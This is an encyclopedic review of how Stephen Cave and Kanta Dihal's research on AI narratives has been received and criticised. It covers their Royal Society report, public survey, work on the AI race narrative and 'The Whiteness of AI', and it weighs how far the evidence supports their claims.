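# Reception and criticism of Stephen Cave's work on AI narratives

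## What Cave and his co-authors claimed, 2017–2019

Stephen Cave is a philosopher at the University of Cambridge. With the literary scholar Kanta Dihal and other co-authors, he argues that stories and images of intelligent machines affect which research on artificial intelligence (AI) goes ahead, who pays for it, how governments regulate AI and what the public thinks of it. Researchers in several fields have since used the claim, tested parts of it or disputed it, though much of the relevant work doesn't mention Cave.

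Cave earned a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Stephen Cave*. By March 2017 he was the Centre's executive director. The Centre had opened at Cambridge in October 2016 as a joint venture with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, funded by a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust. Dihal joined the Centre after an Oxford doctorate on how writers explain conflicting interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children. She stayed five years and is now an associate professor in science communication at Imperial College London, according to the college's page *Kanta Dihal*.

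In an interview with Armstrong (2017), *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, Cave warned of a "GMO moment", a public revolt against AI like the one against genetically modified crops. He thought this was as big a risk as the technology itself, because people would lose the benefits of AI. He said that he did not lie awake fearing robots with machine guns. He also complained that people mostly pictured AI as a humanoid android and tended to see AI and humanity as rivals.

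### The Royal Society report

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, ran the AI Narratives project jointly with the Centre. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops for more than 150 people, including AI scientists, literary scholars, historians, journalists and policymakers. At one workshop, participants discussed which stories about intelligent machines are prevalent and where they come from. At another, they reviewed public debates about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. A two-day meeting in July 2017 covered myths about AI and the role of the arts and media. Broadcasters and artists joined the last workshop to discuss how people should talk about AI. Seven authors, including Cave, Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon, wrote up the discussions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*,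 published in December 2018.

Cave and his co-authors defined their subject broadly. Borrowing a phrase from the theorist Mieke Bal, they described a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts" that tells a story. AI narratives are fictional or non-fictional portrayals of any machine to which people have ascribed intelligence. The term therefore covers the golden servants in Homer's *Iliad*, the *Terminator* films, a newspaper report on machine learning and an advertisement for a voice assistant.

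Cave and his co-authors wrote of a single "narrative ecosystem" that influences the research, reception and regulation of AI, without estimating how much each part contributes. This breadth makes the claim harder to support. Few people would dispute that news coverage affects what readers think of a technology, but evidence of that does little to support the much bolder claim that a film about a killer robot changes a regulator's decision.

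They found three faults in the prevailing stories about AI in the English-speaking West, especially the UK. First, the machines mostly have humanoid bodies. They thought this understandable, since people take themselves as the model of intelligence, imagine machines doing human jobs, and need actors for films. But the human bodies come with exaggerated sexual characteristics, as in the muscular T-800 of *The Terminator* or the conventionally beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina* (2014). Second, the stories are extreme, with AI either abolishing work and disease or enslaving everyone. Third, a narrow range of people write the stories and appear in them, often in ways that repeat stereotypes of gender and race, a theme that Cave and Dihal developed in 2020.

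Before the workshops began, the authors had already identified a gap between the stories and the science, a prevalence of fearful stories, and a lack of diversity in who tells them. They gave these as their reasons for undertaking the project. The report is better read as an elaboration of those beliefs than as a test of them.

Studies of news coverage from the same period fit the belief about fear rather badly. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of the *New York Times* and found its discussion of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years. The Reuters Institute, in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly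 60% of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and the coverage often amplified companies' own claims for AI. British newspaper readers in 2018 therefore probably saw more stories about product launches than about killer robots. However, neither study covers fiction, and commercial hype is one of the extremes that the Royal Society report criticised.

### Four routes from story to consequence

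In their 2018 Royal Society report, Cave and his co-authors argued that stories about AI have consequences because most people know little about how it works. People therefore form their expectations from the applications they have used and from prevailing stories about the future. In the authors' view, those stories dealt either with a very small part of AI research or with machines that were decades if not centuries away. They traced four kinds of harm to this mismatch between the stories and the research.

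Cave and his co-authors claimed that utopian stories lead people to expect more than the technology can yet deliver. Developers and communicators may then over-promise, which raises expectations further and creates a bubble. When the technology falls short, the bubble bursts, and the public may lose confidence in both the technology and its advocates.

Cave and his co-authors argued that false fears misdirect debate. People arguing about humanoid robots may overlook problems that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost privacy or fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. They thought a debate about the future of work is similarly misdirected if it covers only robots directly replacing humans and ignores new forms of business. Fear, they added, can also put people off a technology that would help them.

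Bad regulation can come about because policymakers believe a misleading story, or because the public believes it and policymakers respond to the public. Officials who expect too much of AI may leave the sector to itself when it needs supportive rules, so that it grows too slowly, or grows fast in directions at odds with social values. Officials who fear the wrong things may stifle innovation, or spend time and money on regulating something that never needed it. (Cave co-wrote a separate paper on one story popular with governments, the AI race.)

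Cave and his co-authors claimed that fields prominent in stories about AI attract a disproportionate amount of research funding, while other fields go without.

Each of these routes has several steps, and each step needs its own evidence. To establish the bubble route, for example, a researcher would have to show that stories raised expectations, that the technology then disappointed people, that this disappointment rather than something else reduced confidence, and that the loss of confidence had some effect. Cave and his co-authors offered nuclear power as an illustration.

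After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some people saw nuclear technology as a new source of energy that would transform society. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", a promise people still cited decades later as an example of an inflated claim. Such excitement led people to expect rapid advances, but progress, though significant, was slower than they had hoped. Cave and his co-authors wrote that this had implications for policy and for public and private investment.

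The history follows the bubble route closely until the last step. For that step, Cave and his co-authors named no policy that changed, no investor who withdrew and no poll in which confidence fell. They also listed the accidents at Windscale (1957), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), which would have shaken public confidence whatever Strauss had said. They drew the account from a workshop of scientists and practitioners who had been at the forefront of such debates, and they acknowledged that it reflected the experiences of individuals. Strauss was also an official making a forecast, so if his case applies to AI, it applies much more directly to the promises of executives and ministers than to novels and films.

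The nuclear case partly counts against Cave and his co-authors' complaint about false fears. Some workshop participants said that dread of nuclear technology had helped, because it led the people who worked on it to build safety into their culture. Cave and his co-authors accepted this, and listed among the lessons for AI that extreme fear can be useful if it brings safety into research and regulation early. This makes "false fears" a difficult category to apply, because anyone who wants to discourage false fears and keep useful ones must already know how dangerous the technology is, which is often what the debate is about.

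### Paired hopes and fears

Cave and Dihal were meanwhile studying why hopeful and fearful stories so often appear together. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), a short history in *Nature*, covered stories from Homer through medieval legends of talking bronze heads to HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They traced the combination to a wish for machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". A perfect servant or soldier needs intellect and agency, but people also fear a machine with a mind of its own that is superior to its owner's.

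Their 2019 article *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* divided this tension into four pairs of hopes and fears, which they drew from English-language Western stories. People hope that AI will let them live far longer (Immortality), but fear that they will become more machine than human in the process (Inhumanity). They hope for freedom from drudgery (Ease), but fear that nobody will need their work (Obsolescence). They hope that AI will meet their desires (Gratification), but fear that they will come to prefer machines to one another (Alienation). They hope for power over others (Dominance), but fear that the machines will use that power against their makers (Uprising). On this view, each hope is unstable because the conditions that would fulfil it also make the matching fear possible.

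### The "Scary Robots" survey

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public about the eight stories. They used an online panel of more than 20,000 people that the market research firm GfK ran for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. The survey was completed by 1,078 people, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Of these, 85% had heard of AI; the others answered no further questions. When asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 622 people replied. The researchers judged 42% of the descriptions plausible, and 25% mentioned robots.

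The researchers then defined AI and showed respondents eight one-sentence statements in random order. For each, respondents said whether they had heard the idea in the media or in conversation, rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated its likelihood on a similar scale. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concern, and scores of 8 to 10 count as excitement or, on the likelihood scale, as a belief that the idea was likely.

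| Story | What AI might do, in brief | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Take over more daily tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
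| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the country's military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only Ease and Immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and colleagues had expected people to like Gratification because its wording was wholly positive. They took the poor response as a sign that people could see the fear behind the hope. They also noted that the two halves of each pair had similar levels of recognition. This is true of Ease and Obsolescence but less so of Dominance, whose 30% recognition is closer to Alienation's than to that of its partner, Uprising.

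Their closing statement that in some places "a majority of people see downsides even in ostensibly utopian portrayals" is stronger than their figures support. By their own cut-offs, concern about the four hopes never exceeded 34%, and the average score for Gratification was 6, slightly on the excited side of the scale.

A survey like this can show how many people recognise an idea, how they feel about it and whether they expect it to come true, but not where the feeling came from. Someone who worries about Obsolescence may have been influenced by films, or may have seen a machine take over a colleague's job. To measure the effect of a story, researchers would have to show it to some people at random, show the rest something else, and compare their views afterwards. Even then, they would have measured only the effect on opinion, and would still need to trace how opinion affects regulation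 or funding.

The survey figures give little support to the idea that hearing a story about AI makes people fear it. Alienation worried as many people as Obsolescence, although far fewer had heard of it, and over half had heard of Ease without much alarm. Eight statements are too few to settle the question, and the researchers admitted that they had accidentally blurred the wording of Obsolescence and Alienation. They did not report whether people who had heard a given story feared it more than those who had not, the comparison that would have come closest to testing the idea. They were surprised that fewer people in the lower income and education group knew the Uprising story (38.7%, against 47.1% in the higher group), because tabloid newspapers often print pictures of the Terminator. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when describing AI, which the researchers considered too few to support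 conclusions. They called for work on where people get these ideas and on what effects other stories might have.

### The evidence as it stood in 2019

The Royal Society report states that it presents the conclusions of workshops, not a systematic review of the research, and it mostly says that stories "can" or "may" have a given effect. It calls the study of AI narratives an emerging field and lists what the field still lacked, including broader studies of media coverage, a large survey of science fiction's influence on AI researchers, and detailed case histories.

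Other statements of the claim left out some of this caution. The report had warned of "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding and regulation, but the Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), omitted the word "potentially". In *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature about the project, the anthropologist Beth Singler, who also co-wrote the report, said that most AI narratives are by and for young white men and that this "directly influences AI researchers and the research they do". "Scary Robots" opens by stating that public communication and perception "will critically influence the adoption and use of this technology", and the only source Cave and colleagues gave for this was the 2018 report. They had outside support, from a House of Lords committee among others, for the view that existing hopes and fears were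 out of step with reality, but it was still a hypothesis that stories were responsible or that harm had followed.

The most direct evidence concerned researchers themselves and was not yet in print in early 2019. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading and identified six areas in which literature plays a part, including career choice, research focus and ethical thinking. The study was a pilot, and interviews cannot show whether a scientist who credits a novel with her choice of career would have chosen differently without it.

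The report's practical advice was modest. Cave and his co-authors thought that controlling public narratives was "neither achievable nor desirable", and recommended instead that people who communicate about AI be frank about uncertainty, that a wider range of people tell the stories, and that institutions make room for public discussion. Most of this is sensible whether or not films influence regulators. The Royal Society press release, however, called for more diverse portrayals in order to "secure public confidence" in AI, an effect nobody had yet tested.

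## How other researchers and policymakers used the claim, 2018–2026

Researchers who cite Cave show only that they know his work, and those who organise a study around "AI narratives" also adopt its vocabulary. It is much harder to show that the work changed what an official or a company decided, and few people have tried.

### The growth of the field

Cave, Dihal and Dillon edited the essay collection *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2020). In their introduction, they justified the subject by saying that people develop AI against a backdrop of stories. This is vaguer than the 2018 report's account of how stories can cause harm, since a backdrop need not change anything in particular.

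The 2018 report dealt mainly with the English-speaking West, a limitation acknowledged in the text. Dihal went on to lead the Global AI Narratives project, and she and Cave edited a second Oxford collection, *Imagining AI: How the World Sees Intelligent Machines* (2023). This wider range also bears on the causal claim, because if stories affect how a society develops and regulates AI, countries with different stories should treat AI differently, other things being equal. But countries such as Japan and Britain also differ in other ways, so comparing them could suggest that stories have an effect but could not isolate it.

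One team explicitly set out to build on Cave and Dihal's work by asking which stories about AI were missing. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 25 academics from the sciences, social sciences and humanities who worked on AI or its future, asking which stories were common, how far these differed from reality, who told them and what they left out. They published the results in 2022.

The interviewees thought the common stories were polarised, showing AI either as a cure for every problem or as a threat to jobs and survival. They blamed the media, science fiction and large technology companies. One wondered how people would see AI if they had met WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the Pixar film, before HAL or Skynet. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses on farms, in factories and in postal sorting, though some admitted these would be boring. Over half wanted more attention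 to AI in art and creative work. Others asked for stories about health, community or social justice.

The researchers acknowledged that they had studied what specialists believed about the stories, not the stories themselves. They also interviewed no members of the public, so their conclusion that the common stories mislead the public rests on the opinion of 25 experts. Almost all of these experts regarded superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, as fiction. They were speaking more than two years before ChatGPT, and progress since then has made their forecast, on which the list of misleading stories depends, look much less safe.

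Some writers now assume without argument that speculation about AI is influential. Grba (2026), an artist and researcher, for example, begins a paper by stating that speculative thinking about AI influences computer science research, industry practice and global politics.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Many researchers who study visions of AI start from the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, rather than from Cave's. She defines sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about.

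Cave studies how stories affect people, including stories that nobody believes or wants to come true, whereas Jasanoff starts from a vision that a community already shares and has built into its institutions. A film about a killer robot is an AI narrative as soon as it is released, but it belongs to a sociotechnical imaginary only if a society takes up its vision and acts on it. In Jasanoff's approach, a national AI strategy is part of the imaginary as well as a result of it, so researchers can describe the strategy's vision without establishing what caused it. The concept is therefore convenient for reading policy documents but less useful for testing whether a story changed a policy. Cave, Dihal and Dillon argued in 2020 that work on imaginaries should explain more explicitly what part narratives play.

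Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, applied Jasanoff's concept to AI risk. They cite the 2020 collection as part of a growing body of research, but take their framework from her. They compared three groups by closely reading one text from each:

| Group | Text | Future it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk proponents, who fear that AI could wipe out humanity | *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills everyone unless governments halt or strictly control its development |
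| Accelerationists, who want faster development and little regulation | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen | Markets and technology bring abundance unless regulators get in the way |
| Critical AI scholars, who concentrate on present harms | *Research Philosophy* (2022), by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can refuse harmful systems |

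For each text they asked what future it describes, which social groups and values it favours, how it portrays science and technology, and how much power over the outcome it attributes to people. They concluded that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy it prefers. They argued that this narrows the options policymakers consider, and recommended that governments instead monitor the actual effects of AI, try policies on a small scale and revise them.

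The charge of determinism seems overstated. The claim that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist is a conditional forecast, and DAIR's text explicitly includes the option of not building a system at all. One text per group is also little evidence from which to describe a whole movement, though Oldenburg and Papyshev present the study as a snapshot.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then found similar assumptions in government policy. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, which assumes that officials can identify the risks in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which assumes that more computation means more danger. But a resemblance between a manifesto and a law does not show that one influenced the other. Legislators might sort products by risk because they have long regulated other products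 that way. The MIRI text also appeared after both the Act and the order, so it can at most represent older ideas that reached the drafters some other way. Oldenburg and Papyshev concede that they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

Two earlier studies that they summarise deal more directly with government. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that such promises create a lock-in, because governments that have invested in a vision need it to succeed. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that groups with a stake in the law held conflicting visions of AI and disagreed with lawmakers about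 how to regulate it. These disagreements are hard to reconcile with any simple account in which a dominant story determines the rules.

### Parliament and the research assessment

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said in its 2018 report, published months before the Royal Society's, that popular hopes and fears about AI were out of step with the technology. Cave, Dihal and Dillon later cited the report to support their own argument, so on the published record the researchers drew on the politicians. But the two groups were not entirely independent, because the Leverhulme Centre had submitted written evidence to the committee, and Dihal's biography mentions advice to the House of Lords on portrayals of AI.

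Six years later, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger made a version of the argument during a House of Lords debate on a bill to create an AI regulator. Lynch (2024) reported in *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear* that he named HAL 9000 and Skynet and said such depictions had "helped fan the flames" among engineers and computer scientists, many of whom had gone on to create the world's biggest technology firms. He spoke of fascination as well as fear, so he may have meant that films inspired these engineers as much as they frightened them. Lynch mentions no research supporting the remark. Lord Ranger backed the bill's aims but opposed a single regulator and the labelling rules, on practical grounds that had little to do with films.

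Cambridge made larger claims in the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the exercise in which the UK's funding bodies grade universities' research. Universities submit case studies of their influence outside academia, and the results affect their funding, so they have good reason to present that influence favourably.

The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a summary of one such case study, credits Dillon and Dihal with alerting policymakers and industry to the influence of stories on how people perceive AI. It mentions collaboration with Boeing and UNESCO but does not name a regulation, budget or product that changed as a result, so policymakers may well have been alerted without changing their plans.

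The funding table in REF 2021's *AI narratives* entry lists nine sums that total about £500,000. The largest, £175,000, was more than a third of the total and came from DeepMind, the Google-owned AI company, which had an obvious interest in how the public sees AI. Smaller amounts came from the accountancy firm PwC, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The table does not show whether DeepMind had any say in the research, and some of the project's conclusions, such as its criticism of commercial hype, were unfavourable to the industry.

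A second case study, the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, has better evidence that Cave personally influenced a decision. In 2018 the UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise it on AI. Cora Govett, an official who worked on the plans, testified at the university's request that Cave "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work" and helped to establish the need for the new body. She credited him with identifying ethical problems and working out policy questions, not with showing that films or news stories distort policy. Her statement is good evidence that officials listened to Cave, but gives very little indication of whether they used his claim about narratives.

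### The AI race as a test case

The race narrative describes AI development as a contest that one country or company must win. It is a better test of the claim than any film because its promoters are easy to identify and officials openly give it as a reason for what they do.

Cave wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who works on AI risk and governance. They were concerned that both talk of an AI race and an actual race could make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for scarce researchers and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

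Talk of an AI race could start one by itself. If American officials wrongly believed that China was rushing to build a decisive technology, they might relax safety rules and refuse to cooperate. Chinese officials might notice, decide that they couldn't risk being slower, and do the same. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore looked for other ways to describe the development of AI that would encourage collaboration.

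The paper won the best paper award at its conference, and researchers still cite it, for example in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The University of Cambridge also claims that the paper affected OpenAI. In February 2018 the Leverhulme Centre hosted a workshop in Oxford that OpenAI and others attended. Two months later OpenAI published a Charter that referred to the importance of avoiding competitive races. According to Cambridge, this echoed concerns that its researchers had raised at the workshop and in print.

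This is the clearest claim that Cave's work on narratives changed a decision, but the case study's only support for it is a link to the Charter, with no statement from OpenAI. People at OpenAI could have worried about races without Cambridge's influence. OpenAI has also used the race narrative when it wanted something from the government, which counts against a deep effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

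#### Is there a race?

Other governance researchers have mostly treated competition as a real problem rather than a way of talking about AI. Their arguments are relevant to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, though they do not address it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI with the nuclear arms race, in which each side pursued its own short-term interests and everyone ended up worse off. On this view, changing the narrative would achieve little, because a company that slowed down would still lose ground to its rivals.

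*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a formal model to work out when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the lagging state is close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. Rhetoric would matter in this model if it made rivals more hostile. That would give Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh a plausible mechanism, but someone would still have to show that rhetoric has this effect.

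In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake even if the race narrative is true. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But they argue that the same assumptions give a rival reason to start a war before it loses, and imply that a race would increase the danger of losing control of the AI.

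By 2025 much of the dispute was about whether the narrative was true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the rhetoric has shifted towards a race, but denies that one is under way. In passages from *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) quoted by *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one, since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He adds that disagreement about the stakes is dangerous. Some people in each country take near-term superintelligence seriously while others regard it as fantasy, and he argues that this undermines national strategies and international agreements. He suggests that nuclear deterrence might not have worked if decision-makers within countries had disagreed wildly about what the bombs could do.

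In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke supported this with evidence about Chinese policy. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the government has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy. According to a Transformer article based on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, China's main AI blueprint never mentions AGI, and the state has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power.

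There is evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, China's latest Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths to it, and the government has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. Overall, there is a fairly good case that China had no state-led crash programme for AGI, but not that the two countries aren't competing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition is inevitable for now. Since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote most of this work, it develops the 2018 argument more than it independently confirms it.

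#### What the race narrative has changed

American governments have adopted the language of an AI race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race" and opened it by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. Companies and their allies use the same language to oppose regulation. Transformer reported that a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran similar advertisements, according to an article in Lawfare. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of an unstoppable race does a different harm by giving governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI.

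The best evidence that the narrative affected decisions comes from the Biden administration, which restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had spoken to senior officials wrote that the aim of every move was to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". This is the kind of evidence needed to support Cave's broader claim, because it connects a belief about AI to a particular policy through accounts from people in the government. However, it doesn't show whether officials were responding to the narrative or to the facts behind it. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and officials could have worried about that without being lobbied.

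Officials also used the narrative to support opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted to win the race by keeping chips from China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, wanted to win it by having the world run on American technology, and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Sacks also cited a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, although DeepSeek released R1 on the same day Trump revoked the order. In that case at least, the race looks more like a later justification than a reason for the decision. The narrative may have led officials to defend every AI policy by its effect on competition with China, while interests and other beliefs determined which policy they chose.

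Warnings about the narrative have had much less visible effect. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) observed that talk of an AI arms race had become more prominent over the previous five years despite warnings that it was polarising and undermined safety. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, challenges the idea again. Its contributors worry less about whether the description is accurate than about whether it could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

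## Critical scholars' objections and the authors' replies, 2020–2026

Much of the direct criticism of Cave and Dihal concerns *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which argues that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine and portray intelligent machines as White. The paper uses "White" for the race and "white" for the colour, a distinction that matters because many robots have white plastic shells.

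They explained the pattern with the White racial frame, Joe Feagin's 2006 term for the stereotypes, stories and images that sustain a racial hierarchy in Western societies. People who see the world through this frame treat White people as the norm and associate them with intelligence, professionalism and power.

### Evidence about portrayals

Cave and Dihal first had to show that people assign races to machines. They cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of a humanoid robot, Nao, to match the skin of White and Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race its colour suggested, and only 7% to 20% said race did not apply. Another study they cite examined comments on videos of three female androids. The Black and Asian androids each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one.

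They then offered four kinds of evidence that AI is usually portrayed as White. Common research robots such as Nao and Pepper are white, and Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, has a White woman's face. Chatbots and voice assistants have no face, so the evidence is their language. The 1966 chatbot ELIZA wrote what one scholar calls standard White middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled that when he asked why the Siri team was not covering African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market.

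To find stock images, Cave and Dihal ran two Google searches in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. Searching for "artificial intelligence" produced many brains and circuits, but the human hands were White and the humanoid robots were white. Adding "robot" produced many more white or White figures. Their examples from film and television include the Terminator, RoboCop, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and the voice of HAL 9000. They named two recent series, *Westworld* and *Humans*, as exceptions.

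The film examples are a list rather than a representative sample, though it is hard to think of many famous Hollywood androids that are not White. The evidence on robots is weaker. Cave and Dihal quote a paper stating that the vast majority of realistic human-looking robots are "Asian or Caucasian", which suggests that Black robots are rare but not that White ones predominate. Bartneck's participants judged robots in human skin tones, so their answers do not show that people see white plastic as indicating race. Bartneck and colleagues wrote only that white robots such as Nao are "presumably White". The evidence supports fairly well the narrower claim that Western film-makers and illustrators who give AI a human face usually make that face White.

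### Interpretations and possible harms

Cave and Dihal considered three explanations for why AI is imagined as White. The first is that White designers and writers may treat White as the default. They thought this insufficient, because the same industries have often given aliens other races, from the Orientalised emperor Ming in *Flash Gordon* to Jar Jar Binks, whom critics called a West Indian caricature. They therefore added that people who associate intelligence, professional work and power with White people will imagine a machine with those qualities as White. Their third, more speculative suggestion was that a White robot servant allows White people to picture a life of leisure with no people of colour in it, even as servants.

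They also described three possible harms. Images of White machines could reinforce prejudice about who belongs in AI, and so affect who enters the field and whom employers hire. The images could also place machines above people of colour in a social hierarchy, so that officials trust an automated decision over the person it concerns. Finally, they could focus public worry about job losses on White professionals while marginalised groups suffer more.

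Cave and Dihal did not measure any of these effects in the paper. They presented the point about automated decisions as speculation, and wrote that all their interpretations and implications "need further investigation". The experiments they cite show that people treat a robot differently according to its apparent race. To test the claim about hiring, researchers would need to show recruiters pictures of White or Black robots and then compare how they assessed human applicants. Cave and Dihal cite no study of that kind.

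### Park and the diversity dilemma

Shelley Park, a philosopher at the University of Central Florida, took up the invitation to investigate further in *More than Skin Deep* (2021). She accepted that AI is mostly White but argued that race has to be considered together with gender. She pointed out that if White designers were making machines in their own image, it would be odd for so many to resemble idealised daughters, wives and secretaries. David Hanson says he modelled his robot Sophia partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife.

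Park also re-examined the stock images. Of the top eighteen results in the search for robots, fourteen had features such as heavy brows, square jaws and broad shoulders, and none smiled. She concluded that journalists and philosophers imagine AI as a solitary White man deep in thought, while companies sell it as an attentive White woman. This distinction improves on the original paper, which had treated the pictures and the products as evidence of the same thing.

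She also doubted that Whiteness in films always stands for intelligence. White machines include vulnerable children, such as David in *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and failing old models, such as Odi in *Humans*.

Park objected that more diverse casting or hiring would leave the White racial frame in place. Cave and Dihal had complained that a White actor voices Bender, the Mexican-built robot in *Futurama*. Park replied that Bender drinks, gambles and visits prostitutes, and that a Mexican actor would have voiced the same stereotype.

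Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, agreed with her on gender, the variety of White characters and the limits of casting. They then argued that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White audiences see White characters as individuals, so these characters can be heroes, geniuses or thugs. Characters of colour represent their whole group and get a much narrower set of roles.

Their main example was *Ex Machina*, in which an inventor, Nathan, asks a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether the android Ava can convince him of her humanity. Ava, the only android portrayed as fully human, is White, eloquent and inventive, and she manipulates Caleb into letting her escape. Nathan's servant Kyoko, who looks East Asian, never speaks and offers herself sexually to both men. Caleb doesn't suspect that she is a machine. Cave and Dihal thought this was because a silent, submissive Asian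 woman is such a familiar stereotype that neither he nor the audience questions it. A Black android, Jasmine, appears briefly and has no head.

This makes the claim more precise, but also harder to refute. A brilliant White android supports it, but a stupid or brutal one is not evidence against it, since the claim allows White characters to be anything. The evidence against it would be a large number of non-White machines in powerful or complicated roles. Cave and Dihal themselves named two: Maeve, who leads the androids' liberation in *Westworld*, and the soldier Anthony Mackie plays in *Outside the Wire* (2021). They may well be right that such characters are rare, but neither they nor Park counted them.

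Cave and Dihal also disagreed with Park about the racial meaning of Arnold Schwarzenegger's muscular body as the Terminator. Park saw the character as a "dark" savage threatening White humanity, while Cave and Dihal saw the muscles as a sign of the mind's mastery over the body, an achievement that White people have claimed for themselves. It is hard to imagine what evidence could decide between these readings.

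Cave and Dihal describe a dilemma for robot designers, which they took from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Continuing to make robots White preserves the existing pattern. But most robots are servants, so making them Black or Asian risks repeating old ideas about race and servitude.

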